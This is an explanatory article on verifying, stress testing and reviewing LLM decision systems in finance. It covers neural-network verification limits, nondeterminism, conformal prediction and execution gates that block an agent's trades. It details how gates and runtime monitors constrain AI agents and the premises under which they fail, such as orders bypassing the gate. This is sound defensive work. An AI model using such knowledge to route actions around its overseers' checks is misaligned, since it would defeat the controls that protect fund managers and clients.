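# Formal verification, stress testing and independent review of LLM-based decision systems in finance

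## What are these systems, and what would count as a safeguard?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. Banks, funds and brokers first used LLMs mostly to summarise and search documents. By 2026 some also used the output in decisions about loans, investments or trades, and a few let software place orders without human approval. An LLM decision system consists of the language model and the data sources, tools, rules and human approvals involved in such a decision. An agent is an LLM decision system that chooses and carries out steps itself, such as retrieving data or placing orders.

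Three possible safeguards for these systems are formal verification (a mathematical proof about what a system can do), scenario stress testing (a trial under a severe shock) and independent review by experts who did not build the system. Engineers and risk managers devised all three before language models existed, for programs with fixed logic and financial models with written formulas. An LLM has billions of numerical parameters and no written rule that leads from a company's accounts to the word "buy", so it is not obvious how far these methods apply to it.

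### From a company report to an order

In a hypothetical example, an LLM agent runs a $100 million share fund under two rules. No holding may exceed 10% of the fund, which is $10 million at its present size. No trade may exceed 10% of the day's available capital, which is $50 million, so the largest trade allowed is $5 million.

The agent's inputs are its standing instructions, a list of the fund's holdings, and that morning's news, such as a retailer's quarterly report. Thousands of other documents may be relevant, far more than anyone would give the model at once, so retrieval software selects from them. It cuts the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The software adds these passages to the instructions and sends the result, called the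 prompt, to the model. The model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to "buy" on one run and "hold" on the next.

If the answer depends on something the prompt lacks, such as the current share price, the model can output a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing a program's name and its inputs. Ordinary software runs that program, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This loop may repeat many times. A tool call to buy $4 million of the retailer's shares takes the same form as one to request a price.

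At that point the model has only produced a line of text, and other software has to act on it before anything happens in the market. An execution gate is software outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules before it reaches the broker. Suppose the fund already owns $7 million of the retailer. The $4 million order is small enough as a single trade, but it would bring the holding to $11 million, so the gate must block it. An order for $3 million may pass. Depending on the design, the broker then executes the order either directly or after a person approves it.

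Because these systems have many parts, one can fail even when its model is good. If the retrieval software fetches last year's report, the analysis will cover the wrong year, however well the model performs it. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that no financial institution should approve an LLM system because its model scores well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They add that a new model, prompt template or retriever can change how the system uses its tools or when it refuses a request, so each replacement requires new tests. They work for the consultancy Prometeia and validate such systems for financial institutions. Their position paper contains no experiment of its own, but the argument hardly needs one because it follows from how the systems work.

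### Systems that advise and systems that act

In most documented uses, a person still makes the decision. In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, began using LLMs to screen every company on the day it enters the fund's share portfolio. According to NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025*, the tools scan a wide range of public information, search further where they find a risk, and flag possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours of the investment. Staff always review the material before making an investment or risk decision. NBIM credits the tools with several sales made before the market reacted, though this is its own assessment.

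Lenders divide the work in a similar way. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, the Singaporean bank DBS is giving about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers a set of agents that perform more than 70 tasks. The agents turn annual reports, industry research and internal records into a first draft of a credit memo, the bank's written case for or against a loan. The bankers then add what they know of the client and the industry, IBS Intelligence reports. In Canada, BMO's *Aura* (2026) describes an assistant that drafts commentary on commercial credit submissions for underwriters to review. TD started with mortgages because the task had clear inputs, clear outputs and a human in the loop, one of its executives said in American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*.

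DBS's software counts as an agent because it carries out research steps itself, but it only advises on decisions about the borrower, and a banker gives the approval. DBS estimates that credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time and wants to cut that time by at least 30%. Some of the saving will come from less typing, but if some also comes from less checking, the banker's approval will be a weaker safeguard.

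By the spring of 2026, ChatGPT users could give the chatbot access to their financial data and ask for analysis, but it could not trade or move money for them, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

In trading, the systems place orders themselves. In March the US broker Public (2026) announced agents that customers set up by describing a strategy in plain words. The customer answers follow-up questions, checks the resulting workflow and switches it on, and the agent then trades whenever the conditions hold. One of the firm's examples is an agent that buys same-day options if a fund tracking the US share market drops more than 1% in the first half hour. The customer approves the logic once and doesn't see individual orders before the agent places them.

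Two months later a larger broker, Robinhood, let customers connect third-party agents to a separate account, so that an agent can reach only the money its owner has put there. In the launch notice, Robinhood (2026) warned that agents may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and that the firm does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" them. In late September it began offering its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user picks an OpenAI or Anthropic model and types an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or sets up a task that repeats every morning. Users can limit how much the agent trades at a time, but the agent seeks approval before each transaction only if they opt in.

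By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents, and Roberts says the agents made nearly 30 million transactions a day. That would be about 200 per account, so the figure probably includes data requests as well as orders. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, had already listed agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 report. According to The Decoder's summary, its concerns include agents that act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or make decisions that are hard to follow afterwards.

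Professional fund managers have been slower to adopt these systems. In June 2024 the European markets regulator ESMA and two research institutes gathered 38 specialists from finance, technology and regulation. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, records that most of the uses these specialists reported were internal, with experts still in charge. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* covered about 3,200 investment strategies and found fewer than 20 firms with AI of any kind deeply built into their process. A $100 million fund with an agent in charge is therefore ahead of common professional practice, although private customers can already buy the same arrangement on a smaller scale.

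### Three safeguards and what each delivers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification in every case the proof covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the example fund, let *F* be the value of the fund, *C* the day's available capital, *h* the fund's present holding in a company and *v* the value of a proposed purchase of its shares. The gate lets the purchase through only if

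*v* ≤ 0.10 × *C* and *h* + *v* ≤ 0.10 × *F*.

Paying cash for shares leaves *F* unchanged, fees aside, so no purchase that passes the gate can lift a holding above 10% of the fund. This proof does not depend on the language model, so it holds however good or bad the order is. But it covers only purchases. If a holding of $9.8 million rises by 5% while everything else stays the same, it grows to 10.24% of the fund without any trade.

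A scenario stress test subjects a system or portfolio to a chosen shock that is severe but plausible. The fund's staff might run the agent through a simulated day on which share prices fall by 20%, or plant a false report of fraud in its news feed, and record the orders it places. The test can expose behaviour that no one thought to forbid, such as selling the whole portfolio into the falling market through $5 million orders that are each within the rules.

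Independent review means that competent people from outside the development team examine whether the design and the evidence for it are sound. Bank supervisors use two terms for this work. Model validation is a critical assessment of whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope, describes effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts with the competence, independence and standing to bring about changes. These conditions rule out several candidates at the example fund. The engineer who built the agent is competent but can hardly be objective about it, while a compliance officer who cannot interpret the test results may be objective but lacks the competence. A consultant may have both qualities but lacks the standing if the fund's managers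 can ignore the report and launch the agent anyway.

These three exercises produce different kinds of results. A proof's conclusion is certain if its assumptions are true. For the gate, those assumptions include that *h* is what the fund actually owns and that every order must pass through the gate to reach the broker.

A statistical estimate has a margin of error even when a test finds no breaches. Suppose the fund's staff switch off the gate in a simulation, let the agent propose 1,000 orders and find that none breaks a rule. If the orders are independent and each has a probability *p* of breaking a rule, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches about 0.3%. An agent that places 20 orders a day places about 5,000 a year, so the clean test is compatible with about 15 breaches a year. In practice the margin is wider, because orders from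 the same simulated day share the same news and much of the same prompt, so they are not fully independent. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Payzun and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, which they call sampling instruments, because a score measures how a model does on a known family of tasks that may not resemble a particular bank's documents and customers.

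No one can calculate a margin of error for a judgment. When a reviewer concludes that a simulated 20% fall was severe enough, another expert can examine the reasons and disagree, and no further computation can settle the matter. The other safeguards still depend on such judgments. Someone has to decide that 10% is a sensible limit before a proof about it is useful, and someone has to choose the shocks for a stress test. Stress testing also mixes the categories, since one run is a single observation, many runs of the same scenario give an estimate for that scenario, and applying that estimate to the next real crisis is a judgment.

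### Permitted decisions and good ones

A decision is permitted if it obeys the rules and good if it rests on correct information and sound reasoning. It can easily be one without the other. The gate would pass a $3 million order for the retailer's shares even if the agent had mistaken a fall in cash flow for a rise, and it would block a $6 million order even if the agent had found a real bargain.

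Profits do not show which decisions were good, at least not quickly. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work at Spain's securities regulator, assessed models' returns and reasoning separately. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index, then tracked portfolios that bet on the five highest-scoring shares and against the five lowest. They also examined how each model had reached its scores, because they considered a pick based on invented figures worthless even if the share went up. The models' reasoning repeatedly contained financial misconceptions, errors carried over from one step to the next, and outdated or fabricated information. When people corrected the reasoning along the way, the models showed a capacity to beat the market,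 and official company filings made their forecasts more accurate.

That study's evidence on reasoning is firmer than its evidence on returns, because ten months is a short record. A single portfolio's average monthly gain over the index would have to exceed roughly 0.7 times the standard deviation of those monthly gains to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, and few professional investors manage that. None of the failures in reasoning would have breached a limit on the size of a holding or a trade.

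Formal proof can establish whether an order is permitted, but not whether it is a good investment. The fund can check an order against the rule "No holding exceeds 10% of the fund" because it can look up the relevant quantities when the order is placed. "The agent buys only shares that will do well" cannot serve as a specification for checking orders because it depends on future prices. Tests and reviewers must assess whether the agent reasons well enough to be trusted with the money.

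## Can the language model itself be formally verified?

The proof about the example fund's gate does not depend on the language model. A proof about the model would be more useful, because it could rule out a class of bad recommendations before any gate had to block them. After training, a neural network is a fixed formula, a long chain of multiplications and additions with a few simple non-linear steps in between. Mathematicians can prove properties of formulas, and engineers already do this for small networks.

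### A proof worked by hand

A verification task consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have everywhere in that region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the property. Showing that none exists proves the property.

Take a toy network that turns an applicant's income into a credit score. Let *x* be the income in units of $50,000, anywhere from 0 to 4. Two hidden nodes compute

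*a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 2),

and the score is *s* = *a* − 0.5*b*. The function max(0, ·) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its name is ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and it is one of the most common non-linear steps in neural networks. Suppose the lender's other software accepts scores only up to 3.5, so the property to prove is *s* ≤ 3.5.

One method, bound propagation, passes the whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Here *a* lies between 0 and 4 and *b* between 0 and 2, so the method's upper bound on *s* is 4 − 0 = 4. This is above 3.5, so the method fails to prove the property, even though it is true. The bound is too loose because it combines the largest *a*, which needs an income of 4, with the smallest *b*, which needs an income of 2 or less, and no applicant has both. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*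 (2021) attributes such mistakes to severe over-approximation, but adds that the approach works well in practice.

The other method splits the problem into cases. If *x* is at most 2, then *b* = 0 and *s* = *x*, which is at most 2. If *x* is above 2, then *b* = *x* − 2 and *s* = 0.5*x* + 1, which is at most 3. This proves that no income gives a score above 3.5.

The same two cases also prove that a higher income never lowers the score, because the score rises by 1 per unit of income in the first case and by 0.5 in the second. A lender would care more about this property, called monotonicity, than about the previous one, but training doesn't guarantee it. If training had produced a weight of 1.5 instead of 0.5, an applicant earning $100,000 would score 2 and one earning $200,000 would score 1, and a verifier would return that pair as a counterexample.

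### What verifiers can handle

Splitting into cases is exact but can be slow, because each ReLU node is either in its zero state or its pass-through state, so a network with *n* of them may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem in this class quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A test from a recent verification competition encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast, exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

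The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. It splits on a node only when it has to. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU nodes. Splitting on every node would have meant about 10<sup>90</sup> cases, but they proved several properties, for example that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

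An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winning tool settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It passes linear formulas through the network's layers instead of the plain ranges used in the hand calculation above, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are still too loose.

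That is a success rate of 94%, but on tasks that the participants proposed and voted for. The networks and properties in the 2026 tasks give a better idea of the limits:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Every point in a box around known paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | The advice is right across a range of aircraft positions and speeds |
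| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel shifts by up to 1/255 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change, from one pixel to all 150,528 |

The largest network in the table is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its property concerns only tiny changes to one picture at a time. Tasks that cover every possible state of a system, as a lender would want to cover every applicant, used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Even for single pictures, verifiers cannot always produce a proof. One of the competition's image classifiers labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and a verifier proved the label correct and stable for 66.0%. On another 6.6%, the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

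Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or left out a required counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Many algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a verdict can change when an output lies very close to the limit. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for tools to supply proofs that others can check. Until they do, a "verified" result depends partly on the verifier, a complicated program, having no bug that affects the result.

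LLMs are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their central step, self-attention, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If *p* and *q* each lie between 0 and 1, then both *p* and *q* are valid upper bounds on their product. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so *q* is a tight bound and *p* is a very loose one. Errors as large as the one from using *p*, repeated over many multiplications and layers, soon make the final bound useless. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two bounds by taking the tighter one. On 1,400 tasks across ten models, the method gave more precise results than the previous best approach in most cases, but took somewhat longer.

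Their models classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the largest kind is TinyBERT, a compressed version of an early language model. The property being verified is that the label does not change when the numbers representing chosen words shift slightly. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is still at a very early stage. The vision transformers in the table had only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

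### A credit-scoring network and an LLM

A conventional credit-scoring network might have 20 numerical inputs and a few hundred nodes. To check monotonicity, the verifier takes two copies of the network, gives them the same inputs except for a higher income in the second, and searches for a case in which the second score is lower. The 2026 version of the competition's standard format is the first that can directly express a property involving two copies of one network. The competition's monotonicity tasks come from engineering, such as predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part, but the mathematics is the same for a credit score.

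With 20 inputs, a proof over the whole range may still be slow. A lender can avoid the search by training the network so that every weight on a path from income to the score is zero or positive. The output of every ReLU node then rises or stays level as income rises, and so does the score. The lender still has to decide which other inputs to hold fixed when comparing incomes. If the debt-to-income ratio is one of them, an applicant with more income must also have more debt. The property should therefore apply to raw income and debt, and the verifier should also check the calculation of the ratio.

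If the network is replaced with an LLM that reads a loan application and writes a credit memo, income is no longer a separate input that a verifier can vary. It is a few characters in a long text, perhaps "$85,000 a year" or a row of payslips. The lender can still check a single application by substituting every whole-dollar income from $0 to $200,000 and running the model 200,001 times. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, this settles the question for that application, but not for any other.

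Testing every possible application is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, as the fragments of text are called, an input of 1,000 tokens has

100,000<sup>1,000</sup> = (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> = 10<sup>5,000</sup>

possible versions. A computer that tested a billion inputs a second would get through about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in a year. If all but ten tokens stayed fixed, there would still be 10<sup>50</sup> versions, enough for more than 10<sup>33</sup> years.

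A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the two-case proof for the toy network did. But both ways of avoiding enumeration break down at the size of an LLM, because the cases multiply and the bounds grow loose. A small LLM has about 7 billion parameters, some 90,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. An LLM also writes one token at a time, so a proof about one run covers only one token of the memo. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, that aims at large GPT models, so the size limit may rise. But none of the competition's networks generates text, and neither do the models that Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested.

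The sentence classifier in the table is a workable compromise. An existing language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to make a two-way classification, such as whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier's task is to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. Such a classifier could screen the inputs to a larger system. But the proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

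### There is no specification for sound judgment

Even with a verifier that could check any property of any LLM in a second, a bank would still have to specify which properties to check. Engineers can define "too close" in feet and seconds for the aircraft networks, but no one has a comparable formula for a sound credit judgment. Repayment, like a future share price, is unknown when the bank decides. Two experienced credit officers can read the same file, weigh a new competitor against a strong order book, and reach different conclusions without either making an error.

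Lenders can specify parts of a model's correct behavior, such as that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score and that changing the applicant's name does not affect it. These properties are worth having, but a network that gives every applicant the same score satisfies both. Faster computers and tighter bounds may make large models easier to verify, but they do not supply the rest of the specification. This is one reason to check each proposed action against explicit rules instead of trying to verify the model.

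### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Verification also assumes that the model is a fixed function, with one output for each input. An LLM behind a commercial service often isn't, even when its operator tries to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero. At that setting, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same text.

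It often doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes rounding differences between runs of an LLM mainly to changes in batch size, the number of customers' requests that a server processes together. Batch size affects how the software divides up its sums, so a busy server may round differently from a quiet one. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the analysis found that the calculations inside an LLM normally repeat exactly if the server receives exactly the same set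 of requests. If "buy" and "hold" are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which comes first, and every later token then builds on a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics processors to the causes, and finds the problem worst in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

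Thinking Machines ran a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times on the same input at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The company then wrote calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size. With these, all runs gave the same text, but a task took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a thread titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum. Operators can therefore make an LLM repeatable if they accept slower answers. A change of processor or software version can still alter the results, so a bank that must explain a loan decision two years later should keep the original output rather than count on regenerating it.

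Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how consistently five models repeated their outputs on financial tasks. The models answered questions about US banks' annual reports, wrote database queries and drafted client summaries, with 16 runs per condition. The table gives the share of identical outputs.

| Model (parameters, where stated) | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
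|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 (8 billion) | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco's data are too limited to support their conclusion that small models suit regulated work and that the largest model they tested is unfit for it in any configuration. Five models from five families do not isolate the effect of size, and Thinking Machines attributes inconsistent output to the software that serves a model, which operators can change. With only sixteen runs, a result of 100% is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 80.6%. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite. The measure also treats any changed character as drift, so a reworded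 sentence counts as much as a reversed recommendation. The experiment does show that a bank cannot assume temperature zero gives repeatable output and has to measure repeatability on its own system and tasks.

Repeatability matters for audits, but as Khatchadourian and Franco point out, it is not the same as correctness. If the example fund's retrieval software always fetches last year's report, a perfectly repeatable model will make the same mistake every morning. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, notes that an agent may repeat a decision because it keeps overlooking the same fact, or may reach the same decision through different checks each time. Someone who sees only the final answers can't tell these cases apart.

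### Guarantees from past errors

Statistical methods can offer a weaker guarantee when a proof is not feasible. One such method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to calculate a range for the next case. Suppose a bank uses an LLM decision system to forecast borrowers' cash flow for the coming year, and it knows the outcomes of 99 earlier forecasts. It ranks the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is $3 million. If the forecast for a new borrower is $12 million, the bank reports a range of $9 million to $15 million, and the true figure will fall within that range with a probability of at least 90%.

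If the new case comes from the same pool as the 99 past cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with *n* past cases and an accepted failure rate *α*, the bank uses the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

This argument applies however the model works and however large it is, though a poor model gets wide ranges. Some verification tools use the same idea. NNV and its successor n2v, both in the 2026 competition, can use conformal methods to put limits on a network's output. The NNV team reports that these methods work better on large networks than its exact methods do, but the guarantees are only probabilistic.

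The 90% is an average over all borrowers. If nine in ten borrowers are established firms and the rest are start-ups, a range that is right for 95% of the established firms and only 45% of the start-ups is still right for 90% of borrowers overall. The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of 99 past cases. For any one set, the true rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90%.

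The more serious limitation is the assumption that the new case comes from the same pool as the old ones. A bank knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so it has little data on the kind of applicant it used to reject. An LLM may have read about a past borrower's later results during training, which would make its errors smaller on old cases than on new ones. And if a recession doubles every error, the $3 million range will cover only the borrowers whose errors would have been below $1.5 million in normal times. The bank will not see this until the outcomes arrive, a year after it made the loans.

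## Can each action be proved to obey the rules before it is carried out?

A fund that cannot verify its language model can still use an execution gate, which checks each of the model's proposals against formal rules and the current state of the account. Computer security specialists have long called such a component a reference monitor. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) lists its classic requirements: no request can bypass it, no one can tamper with it, and it is small or orderly enough for people to evaluate. A gate with a dozen rules can meet the last requirement, unlike an LLM with billions of parameters.

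### Checking one order

Suppose the example fund, worth $100 million, holds $8 million of a share, and the agent proposes to buy $3 million more. An SMT solver would receive the question in roughly this form, with amounts in millions of dollars and each operator written before the quantities it applies to:

```
(declare-const F Real)   ; value of the fund
(declare-const C Real)   ; capital available today
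(declare-const h Real)   ; present holding
(declare-const v Real)   ; proposed purchase
(assert (= F 100.0))
(assert (= C 50.0))
(assert (= h 8.0))
(assert (= v 3.0))
(assert (<= v (* 0.1 C)))         ; trade limit
(assert (<= (+ h v) (* 0.1 F)))   ; holding limit
(check-sat)
```

The order is within the trade limit, because $3 million is less than $5 million, but it would raise the holding from $8 million to $11 million, above the $10 million limit. The constraints cannot all be true at once, so the solver returns "unsat" and the gate blocks the order. If the agent proposes $2 million instead, the holding comes to exactly $10 million, the solver returns "sat" and the order passes.

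With every quantity known, this amounts to two comparisons, and a line of ordinary code would do the job. A solver is more useful before the gate goes live, when engineers can leave the quantities open and search for any combination that the gate would wrongly pass. Suppose each purchase costs a fee *k*, which comes out of the fund. The engineers ask whether any values satisfy both

*h* + *v* ≤ 0.10 × *F* and *h* + *v* > 0.10 × (*F* − *k*).

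If *k* is zero, no such values exist, which proves the result for every possible purchase. If *k* can be positive, the solver returns a counterexample, such as the $2 million order above with a $10,000 fee. The fee reduces the fund to $99.99 million, so the $10 million holding is 10.001% of it. The engineers can correct the gate by subtracting the fee from *F* before the comparison. They must also compare the fund's other holdings with the smaller total, because the fee slightly raises each one's percentage.

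### From one order to every order

A proof by induction extends the result from one order to any number of them. At the start, no holding exceeds 10% of the fund. If no holding exceeds 10% before an order, and the order passes the gate, then no holding exceeds 10% after it. Therefore no sequence of approved orders can break the limit, however poor the agent's reasoning is. Testing can't guarantee this, because even after 1,000 orders without a breach, there could still be several breaches a year.

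The argument depends on four premises:

1. Every route to the broker passes through the gate.
2. The gate's figures for the fund, its capital and its holdings are right when it decides.
3. The formal rule matches what the fund's managers meant.
4. The gate's code applies the rule correctly.

Engineers can prove the gate's code is correct because the gate is a small program with fixed logic. Whether every route to the broker passes through the gate depends on the architecture, above all on which programs hold the password or key that the broker accepts. Translating the managers' rule into logic is hard enough to need separate treatment.

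Keeping the gate's figures accurate is difficult. Suppose the agent orders $2 million of the share and then, before the broker reports the purchase, orders another $2 million. If *h* counts only completed purchases, the gate uses $8 million as the holding for both orders, and the fund ends up with $12 million. The gate therefore has to add outstanding orders to *h* and decide on one order at a time. It also needs a firm value for *v*. An order to buy 100,000 shares at the market price has no fixed cost, but setting a maximum price of $20 per share limits the cost to $2 million.

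### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

US brokers have had to apply hard limits to automated orders since before LLMs existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that provide this access to customers, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

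The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. The controls must be "reasonably designed", which is a much weaker standard than proof. The example fund is not a broker, so the rule does not apply to it directly, but its broker must run these checks on the fund's orders. The orders therefore go through two sets of checks, the fund's own and the broker's, with different limits.

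Knight Capital, a US broker whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in US shares, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. On 1 August 2012 its software went wrong for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the cause to a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. In late July a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on.

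The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on for this and had not retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server sent order after order for customers who already had their shares. From 212 customer orders it generated about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own.

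Knight's software followed fixed rules and involved no language model or randomness. It had controls, but they did not meet the premises of the induction. The checks on customers' orders came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, so the faulty orders went out unchecked. Some of Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. One part of its system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

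Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Staff were supposed to enforce it by watching a screen that showed positions after the trades, did not show the limits, and lagged on busy days. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit that blocked orders could have stopped the server almost at once.

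Knight had reviewed its controls too. According to the SEC (2013), which fined the firm $12 million, the review mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, and gave too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A fund that proves its gate correct could make the same mistake if no one checks for orders that bypass it.

### A breach without an order

The induction covers changes that result from orders, but price changes can also push a holding past its limit. This can happen when the holding's own price rises or when the fund's other assets lose value. Suppose the fund holds $9.8 million of a share, and its other assets fall by 6%, from $90.2 million to $84.8 million. The fund is now worth $94.6 million, and the holding makes up about 10.4% of it. The agent placed no order, so the gate ran no check. A fall of just over 2.2% in the other assets would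 have been enough to take the holding past 10%. Withdrawals have the same effect. If the fund pays $5 million in cash to departing investors, a $9.8 million holding becomes 10.3% of what remains.

The fund's managers can make such breaches less likely by setting a lower limit for purchases. If they want a holding to stay within 10% after every other asset falls by a fraction *d*, they should let purchases take it no higher than

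0.10 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.10 × *d*)

of the fund. For a 6% fall this is about 9.5%, and for a 20% fall about 8.2%. The formula is exact, but someone has to choose *d*, and a larger fall is always possible.

After a breach of this kind, the fund has to sell about $340,000 of the share to get back to 10%. A gate that blocks every order leaving a holding above 10% would block a sale of $200,000, because that sale would only bring the holding down from 10.4% to 10.1%. Sales therefore need a separate rule, for example that any sale of shares the fund owns may pass if it is within the trade limit. The gate cannot place the sale itself, so the fund also needs software or a person to watch for breaches and act on them.

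### Rules about sequences of actions

Some rules apply to several orders together. To stop the agent from selling the whole portfolio through a series of permitted $5 million orders, the managers might cap total sales at $15 million a day. The gate keeps a running total and blocks the fourth $5 million sale of the day.

Other rules concern the order of events, such as "a person must approve any purchase above $3 million before the agent makes it". Engineers usually write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program called a runtime monitor tracks whether the events so far comply. For the approval rule, the monitor needs only two states, "no approval" and "approved". It starts in "no approval" and moves to "approved" when a person gives approval. It allows a purchase above $3 million only in the "approved" state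 and then returns to "no approval", so each approval covers one purchase. The monitor doesn't have to store the full history, because its current state contains everything the rule depends on.

Monitors cannot enforce every rule that temporal logic can express. For example, a monitor can never establish that a fund has broken the rule "The fund eventually corrects every breach of the 10% limit", because however long a breach has lasted, the fund might still sell enough to correct it tomorrow. Adding a deadline of two trading days lets the monitor detect a violation, but the violation is then a failure to sell, which a program that can only block orders cannot prevent.

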